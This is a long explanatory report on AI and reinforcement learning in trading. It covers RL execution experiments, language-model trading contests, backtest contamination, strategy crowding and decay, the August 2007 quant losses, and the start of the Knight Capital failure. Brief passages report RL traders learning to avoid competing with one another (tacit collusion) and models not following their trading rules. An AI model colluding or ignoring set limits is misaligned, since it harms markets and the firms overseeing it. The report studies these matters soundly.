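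The interns then trained RL systems in a simulator built from past market data. Their first method, soft actor-critic (SAC), needs less data because it reuses old experience. It learned jagged policies, in which a small change in market conditions could cause a large change in trading. Nobody could explain these jumps, so the interns concluded that the system had probably fitted noise in the training data. Starting each practice day from a random position made the system explore more but did not remove the jumps.

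PPO, which learns only from freshly generated experience, produced smoother policies. The interns then gave PPO a memory because the latest market data alone omits important information. They tested every method with short-term forecasts of varying accuracy. PPO with memory earned the most simulated profit, followed by PPO without memory, SAC and the hand-written rule.

The post's text gives no figures for these gains. The RL systems also did not always reach the target, and PPO tended to stop short. This could make its results look better than they are, because a buyer who skips the last and most expensive shares pays a lower average price than one who buys the full amount. The interns suggest adjusting the reward so that the systems fill their targets more reliably.

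None of this was end-to-end, because RL handled only the timing. Other models supplied both forecasts, and people fixed the target and the permitted direction. The interns also spent much of the project working out why methods failed. The project shows what kind of problem the firm thought suitable for RL in 2026 and how much human work a narrow version still needed, though an internship project can't show what the firm's permanent staff run in live trading.

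### When a learning trader beats a person

Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Limits of AI Trading* whether RL traders would beat people if the practical obstacles disappeared and the traders learned as well as possible.

The model has one asset, traded in repeated rounds. At the end of each round it pays an amount *v*, which nobody knows in advance. Each human trader receives a private, imperfect estimate of *v*. "Cursed" humans use their own estimate correctly but ignore what they could learn from the market price about other people's estimates. Sophisticated humans use both. The AI traders have no private estimates. They try out rules for how much to buy at each price and favour those that earned more profit. Noise traders buy and sell at random.

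A trader who buys *x* units at price *p* earns (*v* − *p*)*x* − (γ/2)*x*², where the second term is a cost that rises with the size of the trade. After enough rounds, every AI trader settles on the same rule:

*x* = (average payoff after price *p* − *p*)/γ

If past payoffs after a price of $10.00 averaged $10.20, and γ is one cent, each AI trader buys 20 units. The AI traders never communicate, but they all learn from the same prices, so they end up trading alike. As their number grows, their combined orders move the price against them, and each one's profit falls towards zero.

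The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders in this model. Cursed humans earn less than the AI only in a narrow range of conditions. If their private estimates are very accurate, they don't need the price, and if the estimates are very poor, the price contains little information for the AI to learn. The AI earns more than cursed humans when each person's estimate is rough but the price combines many estimates into a good one, provided random trading is light enough not to hide that information. In the paper's numerical example, cursed humans always earn more if the volatility of random trading is above 0.3, and the AI can earn more at some levels of accuracy if that volatility is below 0.15.

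The result about sophisticated humans is less surprising than it sounds, because they have all the AI's information plus a private estimate. They could copy the AI's rule if it were the best available, so they should never do worse. Gwern's proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool uses the same argument, except that the agent has extra actions rather than extra information.

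Whether the conclusion applies to real firms depends mainly on who has the private information. The model assumes that humans do, but a firm such as Hudson River Trading feeds vast amounts of data into its trading models, which may have much more information than a person watching a screen. Each round in the model is also independent of the last, so the AI gains nothing from planning ahead, which is the main reason to use RL. Other assumptions help the AI, which can learn for as long as it needs in a market whose basic conditions never change. The model also assumes that no AI trader is big enough to influence prices alone, but Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that RL traders with more influence can learn to avoid competing with one another.

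### Halperin's case for RL

Igor Halperin, a researcher at Fidelity Investments, has long argued that finance neglects RL. In the Risk.net article that quoted Taylor, Halperin called it the best and most natural way to solve most problems in quantitative finance. Managing a portfolio, hedging an option and selling a large holding all involve a sequence of decisions in which each choice changes the options available later. A forecast made at one moment isn't enough to work out how to account for those effects. Halperin also argued that earlier failures came from using the wrong kind of RL. Basic Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state, copes badly with noise and could not manage a portfolio of 500 stocks. Halperin said a variant called G-learning could handle both.

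The 2025 guide includes an encouraging demonstration by Ritter, in which a learner traded a simulated price that kept drifting back to a fixed level. It found a profitable strategy without being given any information about this pattern or about trading costs, although its decisions were erratic at prices that were rare in training. The training took ten million steps, equivalent to 40,000 years of daily prices or about 430 trading days of prices taken every second.

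Halperin's work with Matthew Dixon on managing clients' wealth had not been tested in practice when Risk.net described it. Taylor thought finance used little RL partly because too few people knew how to apply it. If so, the shortage should have eased, because AI companies now use RL routinely to train chatbots. Yet Halperin, Kolm and Ritter wrote in 2025 that RL in finance was in its early stages and far from "a fully autonomous 'Skynet' for trading". They advise firms to choose well-defined problems and to combine RL with human expertise, which is close to what JPMorgan, RBC and the Hudson River interns did.

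Better algorithms and simulators could remove some of the obstacles, and Halperin may prove right about hedging and execution. The shortage of evidence over long horizons is harder to fix, because no algorithm can add years to the market's history. A system that already knew a lot about companies and economies before seeing any prices would need to learn less from that history.

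## How well do language-model agents trade when left to themselves?

Unlike the trading firms described so far, several startups and universities have given the general-purpose language models behind chatbots an account and told them to make money. These agents choose and place their own trades without anyone's approval, so the trials come closer than any other public evidence to testing the kind of agent Gwern expects to win.

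### One agent and one trade

Nof1, a US startup, began the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, on 18 October 2025. It gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies. A language model does nothing until it receives text, so Nof1 built a harness, a program that prompts the model, reads the answer and passes any order to the exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes this cycle, which repeated every two or three minutes.

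One part of the prompt contained standing instructions on fees, position sizes and the format of answers. The other listed recent prices and volumes for six cryptocurrencies, standard indicators calculated from them, and the state of the account. The models' goal was to maximise profit. Nof1 gave them no news, no tools and no long record of earlier exchanges.

The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and allow leverage, meaning a position can be larger than the money behind it. The contest capped leverage at 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language review. A model could bet on a coin rising or falling, hold, or close a position. Each order had to include a price for taking profits and a price for cutting losses.

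Nof1 published one trade in full. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. It planned to sell at $111,000, or at $106,361 if the price fell. Over the next 16 hours, the harness prompted the model 443 times. Each prompt included the plan, and the model kept to it every time. When bitcoin reached $111,000, the position closed automatically with a gain of about $1,840, or 18% of the account, on a price rise of less than 3%. If the price had instead fallen 1.5% to the lower selling price, the account would have lost about a tenth of its value.

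Other trials give the agent more freedom to gather information. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides tools for checking prices, searching the web, reading financial news, doing arithmetic and trading, and the agent decides what to look up before it acts. If it tries to spend more cash than it has, the software rejects the order and the agent must reconsider.

Such an agent is autonomous on some of the five features and bounded on others. Its goal is as broad as "make money", and it can change its strategy at every prompt without approval, which none of the leading firms has described allowing. But it has only a few possible actions and a short memory, and it can't rewrite its instructions, raise its leverage cap or prevent Nof1 from switching it off.

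### The contests of late 2025

The first round of Alpha Arena lasted 17 days. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, reported that Qwen3-Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $5,799 left, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,445, Grok 4 $4,208 and GPT-5 $4,126. The six together lost about 30% of their money. Published figures for the losing models vary. For example, Sina puts Claude's loss at 31% instead of 42%.

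The contest had no benchmark, such as the return from holding bitcoin. Qwen made only 43 trades, with high leverage. Gemini made 238, and the trading costs added to its losses.

In the next round, from 20 November to 3 December 2025, eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares. Each entered four contests with $10,000 in each, or $320,000 in all. According to ForkLog, the first contest gave the models news, memory and a chance to improve their own methods. The second stressed protecting capital, the third let the models see their rivals' results, and the fourth required high leverage.

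Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their capital, according to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12% over all four contests and 35% in the one where it could see its rivals. It placed 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, which had traded infrequently in the first round, placed 1,418. One contest is not enough to tell whether Grok traded less because it saw the rankings.

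Three academic trials ran at about the same time, using simulated accounts and live prices. In AI-Trader, six models traded shares from 1 October to 7 November 2025 and cryptocurrencies from 1 to 14 November. The table shows their percentage returns.

| Model | US shares | Chinese shares | Cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.56 | 1.31 | −14.80 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 8.39 | −1.23 | −12.18 |
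| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.11 | 0.84 | −15.30 |
| GPT-5 | 1.56 | −3.53 | −16.41 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.39 | −3.86 | −16.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06 | −1.53 | −18.63 |
| Market benchmark | 1.87 | 1.65 | −14.30 |

Half the models beat the US benchmark, none beat the Chinese one, and only DeepSeek beat the cryptocurrency index. Fan and colleagues trace part of DeepSeek's US result to 10 October, when it found news of a tariff threat and cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%. Two weeks later, in the Chinese market, it relied on a single unchecked news report and missed a rally.

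*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Once a day, each model divided its money among 15 US shares and cash, and separately among bets on ten questions on the prediction market Polymarket. All 21 made money on shares, from 1.8% to 6.3%, so a gain there is weak evidence of trading skill. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, and the worst lost 58%. A model's general ability, as rated by people in the chatbot comparison LMArena, had almost no correlation with its return on shares (0.05) and a negative correlation with its return on Polymarket (−0.38).

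*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combined four agent designs with five models in Agent Market Arena. For two months, each agent made one decision a day on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. Changing the design affected results more than changing the model. The design that did best on Tesla shares returned 41% with GPT-4.1, but holding the shares returned 47%. The agent's return was steadier, which gave it a slightly better ratio of return to risk.

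### How often does luck win?

The blog Flat Circle compared 11 trading contests. All had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Costs and luck would produce about the same results without any skill. If six models with no skill take similar risks, each finishes first one time in six. If there are also no costs and their results are independent, each has an even chance of making money, so at least one profits in 63 contests out of 64.

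Suppose one of the six has skill, with a yearly return equal to its volatility, and the other five have none. Over 17 days, its expected lead is √(17/365), or about 0.22 standard deviations. It finishes first about 22% of the time, hardly better than the 17% expected from luck. If the contest lasted a year, it would win about 45% of the time.

Larger bets also raise a model's chance of ranking first by profit. If one of six unskilled models bets twice as much as the others, it finishes first about 29% of the time and last just as often. The skilled model in the 17-day contest finishes first less often than that.

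We can learn more about behaviour from a short contest, because it records thousands of decisions. Nof1 found that Claude rarely bet on falling prices and that trivial changes to the prompt altered how the models traded. Qwen's jump from 43 trades to 1,418 suggests that these habits may not last, although the harness and the market had also changed.

### Trials with 2026 models

Newer models have not yet done clearly better. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues gave ten models $100,000 accounts and live currency prices for six weeks from April 2026. According to HKU Business School's announcement, *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2, though the announcement credits the best return to Kimi in another place. GPT-5.4 took little risk and roughly broke even, while Claude Opus 4.6 made more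 than 1,000 trades and lost money. With ten models trading for six weeks, a spread this wide would not be surprising even if the models were equally skilled.

*LiveMACE* (2026) scored both how models worked and what they earned in simulated trading from 13 April to 13 May 2026. GPT-5.4 had the highest published score for using its tools but followed its trading rules less well than three of its four rivals. That weakness would be a concern for a firm that relied on prompt instructions to limit an agent.

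The largest record comes from agents that ordinary users set up and paid for. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two groups run by their own company. In the first, 3,505 accounts, all using the same Qwen model, traded real money for 21 days from 26 February 2026. They traded memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose prices depend mostly on their popularity. The median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and 16% made a profit. The market charged 2.3% per trade, so trading a whole account 30 times would halve it even if prices never moved.

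In the second group, from June to August 2026, several hundred agents traded cryptocurrency futures, mostly with simulated money. Over four days in mid-August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human retail traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may make people look better than they are. But the simulation also made the agents look better by leaving out some of the costs of real trading.

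Barton and colleagues found that the settings around the model determined its behaviour more than its reasoning did. Users chose a risk level on a five-point slider, and each step raised leverage by about 0.4x. Typical leverage was 5x in both the calmest and the most volatile markets. The company had agents calculate how far the price would have to move to wipe out a position. Agents that stated the figure took the same risks as agents that didn't, and had positions wiped out more often (5.8% of trades against 1.2%). Automatic exits at a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, but the agents still lost money.

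This supports the common practice in trading firms of putting limits outside the strategy. It also suggests that choosing a better model may matter little for now. When the company gave three recent models the same 416 recorded trading situations in June 2026, their decisions were indistinguishable in quality. Claude Fable 5 cost $204 to run, and Qwen3.7-Plus cost $8.

### Why past data flatters a language model

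Testing on past prices would provide years of evidence at once, but a language model may already have learned what happened from its training data, which ends at a cutoff date. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual US shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without showing it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its cutoff, its guesses were only weakly related to the actual moves, and the relationship may have been due to chance.

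A language model's memory of past prices can inflate its backtest results. If shares typically move 5% in 20 trading days, a trader who predicts the direction correctly 75% of the time gains 0.75 × 5% − 0.25 × 5% = 2.5% per period, or about 36% a year, and in a backtest all of that gain could come from memory.

Backtests can also mislead by mishandling the timing of news. Many match headlines to prices by date, so a program that trades at the 4 p.m. close can react to news published that evening. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. It earned 0.32% per trade with headlines matched by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when the test used actual publication times and traded at the next morning's open.

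Wang therefore hid company names and dates in many of the runs, released each headline only after its publication time, and ran six models 91 times through parts of 2020, 2022 and 2026. No run showed a significant alpha, the return beyond what the market and common investing styles would have earned. The agents' picks did no better than randomly chosen shares from the same industries. In 2026, up to 11 November, no model had an average return above 8.1%, while a fund tracking the US market returned 12.1% and a simple rule that follows price trends returned 19.0%.

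The agents did carry out instructions reliably. Adding a rule to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain cut a GPT-based agent's stock holdings by 30 percentage points. Wang concludes that people should supply the source of profit and let agents execute the rules. The models were small or mid-sized, though, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

### Optiver's exam

Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* reports how language models performed on the exam that the market maker gives its interns. The median intern scores 61%, and the models did about as well as the interns in many areas. They handled most of the mathematics, and in simulated market-making games they could calculate a fair value and recognise adverse selection. Their mistakes were mostly in harder cases, such as setting prices around elections.

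The second test was a simulation for traders with six months' experience. Recent models did better than older ones but worse than Optiver's traders. Optiver describes three main faults, which the earlier order book can illustrate.

- **Updating beliefs.** A model might see heavy buying, raise its estimate of the share's value from $10.01 to $10.04, and buy at $10.02. When heavy selling followed, it would often leave its estimate at $10.04.
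- **Committing to good bets.** Models could explain that a trade is worth making when its average result is positive, but they traded too little or hedged instead. They also sometimes traded at a loss with customers they had correctly identified as better informed.
- **Foreseeing reactions.** Models could sort other traders into types, but they struggled to predict how those traders would respond over time, including to the models' own orders.

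The article has no date and its text names no models, so it can't show how the newest ones would do. Optiver also recruits traders, and has a reason to tell them that they "still have the edge". But the article's second finding agrees with Azhang's complaint that models size their positions badly. Experienced people may still have an advantage in choosing bet sizes. When Elm Wealth (2026) had five expert traders guess the direction of markets, they did about as well as Claude and ChatGPT, and most of the traders chose sensible bet sizes.

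### What would a convincing test look like?

In these contests, a single general model forecasts prices, sizes the bets and decides when to trade, using public data and acting at intervals of minutes to days. Leading firms such as Jane Street and Hudson River Trading split this work between specialised models and separate software. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects that a contest agent would perform better inside a good hedge fund, with its research and faster trading. Nobody has shown this in public. According to ThinkAdvisor, Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects the first people with a successful agent to keep quiet about it, because they would make more money trading with it than publicising it.

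The agents' losses give firms a reason not to let them trade unsupervised today, but that reason would disappear if the agents became profitable.

A better public test would run each model many times. Wang found that two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points between two models, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need more than 80 runs of each. Runs over the same weeks all face the same market, so the test would also need to cover periods of rising, falling and crashing prices after the models' cutoff dates.

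Testing a narrower skill can produce independent results faster. Optiver is supporting Explaining Markets, a contest in which AI systems respond to company earnings announcements for a quarter, with each announcement providing a new result. But predicting the response to earnings is only part of trading, since a system that did it well would still need to choose its bets.

The accounts would also have to be larger, because an order worth a few thousand dollars barely moves the price of bitcoin, while a firm managing billions pays more for each extra share it buys. Simulations should charge for this price impact as well as for fees and borrowing. They should also include a simple trend rule and an index fund that face the same costs, because a rising market can make every agent look skilled.

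Finally, the opponents would have to be live and able to adapt. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated markets with increasing manipulation and concluded that the agents did not really adapt. A simulator's designers decide in advance how the manipulation works, but real rivals can study an agent's habits and change their own in response. In the memecoin market, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts, all running the same model, bought the same coin within an hour. A rival who could predict that hour could buy first and sell to them.

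## How do trading strategies adapt when markets change?

A rival who worked out when the memecoin accounts would buy could have profited only until the accounts' owners changed the software or ran out of money. Profitable patterns in professional markets disappear too. In *Wrestling the World into Rows* (2026), an episode of Jane Street's podcast, the former commodities trader Eric Mannes calls finance "anti-inductive". Other traders find the same market pattern and compete the profits away, whereas an effect in physics remains after somebody discovers it. Strategy decay is the loss of a strategy's profits as others find it or the market changes.

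To stay profitable, a trading firm therefore has to keep changing its strategies. Firms mostly do this by replacing one bounded program with another, rather than by running a persistent goal-pursuing agent that revises its own strategy. Some economists have borrowed ideas from biology to explain how a whole market can adapt in this way.

### Markets as ecosystems

The efficient markets hypothesis holds that prices incorporate all information rationally and instantly, so no pattern that traders could profit from should remain. But if there are no profits, nobody has a reason to do the research and trading that make prices accurate. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) starts from this problem.

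The MIT economist Andrew Lo proposed an alternative in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), in which investors follow simple rules that have worked well enough so far. They make mistakes and learn from them, and competition removes those whose rules stop working. In an interview with the CFA Institute's magazine, Lo compared this process to the natural selection of bacteria and sea slugs. Under this hypothesis, a market might be nearly efficient while many skilled traders pursue the same opportunities, and less efficient after conditions change.

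Andrew Lo told Brian Eastwood of MIT's business school that the efficient market hypothesis is incomplete rather than wrong. Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis lets efficiency rise and fall, so it can fit almost any history of prices. To test it, researchers need to know which strategies are in the market and how much money is invested in each.

J. Doyne Farmer, who worked at a trading firm called Prediction Company, compares markets to ecosystems in *Market force, ecology, and evolution* (2002). The paper treats each strategy as a species and the capital invested in it as its population. A strategy that makes money attracts capital and grows, while one that loses money shrinks. The allocation of capital corresponds to natural selection, and the creation of new strategies to mutation. People who trade for reasons other than profit, such as a saver selling shares to buy a house, correspond to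 plants, because their money feeds the speculators.

The analogy fails in a way that matters for the dispute about agents, because genetic mutations are random, while people invent strategies on purpose when they need them. Farmer calls financial innovation "Lamarckian", after the biologist Lamarck, who thought animals could pass on traits acquired during their lives.

### A market with three species

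Scholl and colleagues simulated a market with one share, one bond and three strategies. Value investors estimate the share's worth from its dividends and buy when the price is below that estimate. Trend followers buy when the price has been rising. Noise traders buy and sell mostly at random. The three rules stay fixed, but each strategy reinvests its profits, so the amount of money it trades with changes.

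When noise traders hold about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%, all three earn about 2.05% a year, barely more than the 2% from holding the stock. Each strategy's return falls as its share of the wealth grows. Near this balance, moving one more percentage point of the market's wealth into trend following lowers trend followers' return by about 0.19 points a year and raises value investors' return by about 0.22 points.

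The relationship is different when value investors hold 55% of the wealth. Extra trend followers then reduce the value investors' returns, while extra value investors increase the trend followers' returns, so ecologists would call the trend followers predators. The same two fixed rules can therefore help or work against each other, depending only on how much money follows each.

The simulated markets tended towards the balance but often strayed far from it, even after 200 years. In one 200-year run, how wealth was divided among the strategies accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing, the gap between the share's price and its underlying value. The worst bursts of volatility came when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers still had plenty.

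These percentages come from a market with three invented strategies, so we can't use them to estimate how much real-market volatility has this cause. Scholl and colleagues present their approach as a complement to market efficiency, and note that a real test would require records of who traded with whom, which few researchers can obtain.

### Crowding in numbers

Suppose a strategy would earn 20% a year on a very small investment, and each $100 million invested in it lowers the return by two percentage points, because larger orders move prices more. Capital costs 4% a year. If *x* is the investment in hundreds of millions of dollars, the yearly profit in millions is

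profit = *x*(20 − 2*x* − 4) = 16*x* − 2*x*²

A sole owner earns the most when *x* is 4. With $400 million invested, the strategy returns 12%, 8 points above the cost of capital, so the profit is $32 million. Investing another $100 million would reduce the return on the whole investment to 10% and the profit to $30 million.

But a newcomer sees a strategy that returns 12% on capital that costs 4%. Investing $100 million in it earns the newcomer $6 million and reduces the first owner's profit by $8 million. Others have a reason to follow as long as the return is above 4%. The table shows what happens when each owner invests the amount that maximises their own profit.

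| Owners | Total invested | Return above cost | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 million | 8.0 points | $32.0 million |
| 2 | $533 million | 5.3 points | $28.4 million |
| 3 | $600 million | 4.0 points | $24.0 million |
| 9 | $720 million | 1.6 points | $11.5 million |
| Free entry | $800 million | 0 | 0 |

Farmer derives the same result for price patterns in general. A single profit-maximising trader halves a pattern, and many independent traders eliminate it. The owners would do better if they agreed to invest only $400 million in total and split the $32 million, but each could then gain by secretly investing more.

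A sole owner can also eliminate the strategy's profits by reinvesting all of them, because the investment will grow past the ideal $400 million until returns only cover costs. Farmer writes from experience that even the best traders struggle to estimate the right size and can easily be wrong by a factor of two. An owner who invests half the ideal amount still makes $24 million, but one who invests twice the ideal amount makes nothing.

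### How quickly profits fade

McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 variables that researchers had found to predict which shares would do better than others. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower after the original study's data ended, and 58% lower after the study came out. A predictor that earned 10% a year in the original study would have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%.

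Some of the original findings were probably due to luck and would have disappeared in new data even if nobody had traded on them. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline as the most that luck could explain, and attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the research and traded on it. Returns fell most for the predictors that had looked most profitable. Returns also stayed higher in shares that were risky or hard to trade, which is consistent with those difficulties keeping competitors away.

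*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a strategy that each day buys the US shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. In the simulations, the strategy earned 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. The 1995 figure is unrealistic because it ignores the cost of adjusting positions in nearly 5,000 shares every day. The decline is more informative, although crowding by traders using similar strategies was only one of its causes. Trading technology and market rules also changed, and share prices became less volatile.

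When a strategy becomes less profitable, a manager can borrow more to make up for it. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund using this strategy needed positions worth almost nine times its capital in 2007 to match the return it had earned in 1998 with positions worth twice its capital. The extra borrowing meant that a bad week in 2007 could cost investors much more.

### August 2007

On Tuesday 7 August 2007, hedge funds that used mathematical models to choose shares began to suffer extraordinary losses, even though the US market rose that day and the next. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bet equal amounts on some shares and against others, so a general rise or fall in prices should have had little effect on them.

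Khandani and Lo simulated what would have happened to their strategy with positions worth eight times its capital.

| Day | Return |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +23.67% |

A fund that kept the same positions would have lost about 4% over the four days. A fund that halved its positions before Thursday would have lost almost 10%, and one that sold everything at Thursday's close would have lost 27%. Khandani and Lo cite a Wall Street Journal report that one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

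They suggest that at least one large fund sold its shares in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also owned. It also had to buy back shares it had bet against, which pushed up the prices of shares that those funds had bet against too. The similar funds then cut their positions, some by choice and some because they had exceeded their lenders' limits, and this moved prices further. Friday's rebound fits this explanation, since a change in what the shares were worth would not have reversed so quickly.

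Khandani and Lo call their account tentative. They had no access to the funds' records, and their simulated strategy was much simpler than a real one. A follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), examined transaction data and found that funds had probably been reducing their positions throughout July. It dates a small wave of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a larger one to the morning of 6 August, the day before the big losses began. From 8 August, market makers also withdrew some of their capital, so fewer traders were available to take the other side of the funds' trades.

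The same simulated strategy had shown almost no sign of trouble in August 1998, when Russia's default set off a crisis for other kinds of hedge funds. By 2007, funds using strategies like it had much more money and were probably borrowing more, so selling by one fund could hurt the rest.

In August 2007, the risk limits that firms place outside their trading strategies probably made some funds sell at the worst time. Each limit worked as intended, but a limit designed for one fund doesn't account for other funds that own the same shares and have similar limits.

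### Shrinking, retiring and redeploying

Suppose the strategy in the crowding example starts to decay, and the return on a very small investment falls from 20% to 12%. If the sole owner leaves $400 million in it, the return drops to 4% and the profit disappears. If the owner halves the investment to $200 million, the strategy makes a profit of $8 million and the other $200 million is free for another strategy. Once even a small investment would return less than 4%, the owner should retire the strategy.

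The hard part of adapting is noticing in time that a strategy has begun to decay. A very fast strategy produces so many results that its decline can show within a day or so, while a slow one produces so few that it could stop working entirely and leave its owner unsure for years. The same shortage of results makes reinforcement learning hard over long horizons.

For slow strategies, firms can't rely on performance data alone. Man Group's tools compare a signal's live results with the original research, but somebody has to decide whether a bad month is bad luck or the signal is losing its predictive power. Mannes describes how traders at Jane Street learn to make such judgements. As a new commodities trader, Mannes went over recent trades with an experienced colleague. They asked why the firm had made each trade, why it had not made more of the good ones, and how it should trade differently.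 Within a couple of months, Mannes was suggesting small changes that the firm adopted.

Managers can also limit a strategy's size before it decays. Farmer writes that successful money managers stop accepting new investors when their funds grow so large that their own orders hurt returns. According to Khandani and Lo, some funds that traded very frequently were adding slower strategies by 2007 because these could absorb more capital.

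A firm can revive a strategy it has retired. Khandani and Lo describe a cycle in which capital leaves a crowded strategy, returns improve for those who remain, and the better returns attract capital again. A firm therefore has a reason to keep a retired strategy's code and keep simulating its results. Firms rarely publish how many strategies they retire or revive, so outsiders can't tell how common revival is.

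### Rivals that learn

Some decay comes from rivals who study a particular firm. Hudson River Trading's *Machine Learning at HRT*, a recruiting page, says the firm's models must cope with "adversarial actors who adapt to our behavior and train against our latest models". It doesn't explain how they do this. Rivals can't normally see the models, but the models' orders affect market data, and anyone who trains on recent data may learn patterns in those orders.

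Suppose a program buys 100 shares at the start of every minute. A rival who learns this can buy 100 shares a second earlier and sell them to the program for a cent more each, making $1 a minute. When the program's owner notices and randomises the timing, the rival's profit disappears. Neither trader's program needs broader goals or new permissions to adapt like this, because researchers or an automatic retraining process outside the program could make the changes.

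In Farmer's equations, one strategy profits from another by taking a position before it does, and loses by holding the same position at the same time. Farmer adds that strategies may have to become increasingly complicated just to keep up as traders try to infer one another's methods.

A firm can't fully prepare for market changes by studying the past. Mannes says that other people respond "in ways that weren't visible in your training data". Jane Street also notes in its recruiting material that its actions influence the data it is trying to model.

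Sometimes the market changes for reasons unrelated to rivals. On 20 April 2020, one US oil contract settled below zero because storage was running out at the delivery point in Oklahoma and few people were willing to take the oil. Jane Street's systems assumed that prices were always positive, and some of them broke. Mannes suggests that some traders who would normally have bought at such a low price may have been unable to because their software could not handle it. If every strategy a firm owns relies on the same false assumption, moving capital between them won't help, and somebody has to see what has changed and write new code.

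### Who is adapting?

Farmer wrote in 2000 that computers made all of Prediction Company's trading decisions without human intervention, using programs the firm had developed through trial and error. This was an early version of an arrangement many trading firms now use, in which fixed programs trade by themselves and people change which programs are in use.

A collection of fixed strategies can adapt a great deal. Suppose a firm runs 500 strategies and replaces the 100 worst each year. After five years it might have replaced almost all of them without any program rewriting itself. The firm can test each new strategy before it trades, and a bad one can lose only the capital it receives. Drexler's model also places the ability to adapt in the process that develops services. On this view, a firm can get the benefits of an adaptive agent without building one.

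One objection is that replacing strategies takes too long. An agent that could rewrite its own strategy would not have to wait for researchers or a committee, but how much time this saved would depend on the cause of the delay. Scholl and colleagues simulated a market in which strategies reinvested anywhere from a tenth of their profits to three times their profits. The market approached its long-run mix of strategies at about the same pace in every case, because the main obstacle was noise in the returns. An agent would face the same noise, so when returns are this noisy it could learn faster only by using other information, such as the fact that oil tanks were nearly full.

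Fast approval would matter much more in fast trading, where a day's results may be enough to show that a new version is better. A committee that met once a week would lose most of the benefit of getting evidence that quickly. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to let software approve its own replacements when they trade in markets that produce evidence within hours. Automated research strengthens that reason by supplying more candidates.

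The other reply is that the agency lies with whoever does the selecting, which is a version of the argument that the firm itself is the agent. Farmer notes that people make the decisions about capital. As long as they do, trading shows only that people can adapt by using bounded programs, not that bounded programs can adapt without an agent.

Selecting trading strategies well takes judgement that a simple rule lacks, so capable AI would be especially valuable there. In the crowding example, a rule that reinvests all profits would push the investment to $800 million and leave the firm with no profit. To stop at $400 million, a selector would have to estimate its own effect on prices. In August 2007, it would have had to judge whether the losses came from forced selling or from strategies that had stopped working, which many experienced managers got wrong.

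A program that moves capital between strategies has very few possible actions, and by that measure it looks bounded. If a firm connected it to a research system that could add new strategies without approval, the combination would be a persistent goal-pursuing agent, even though every program that sent an order was bounded. A firm that let software adjust the size of approved strategies, under a cap set by people, would not have created such an agent.

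## How did Knight Capital lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

A cap on positions protects a firm only if software enforces it. Knight Capital had a $2 million cap on the account that held its mistaken trades on 1 August 2012, but the cap was not connected to the program sending the orders. Within 45 minutes of the market opening, Knight held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

Knight was a large, experienced firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

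### An old function with no counter

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that takes a customer's order, splits it into smaller orders and sends them to exchanges. The router has to count the shares it has traded so that it stops at the customer's total.

Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order could still trigger it. In 2005, its engineers moved the code that counted filled shares to an earlier point in the router's sequence. They did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

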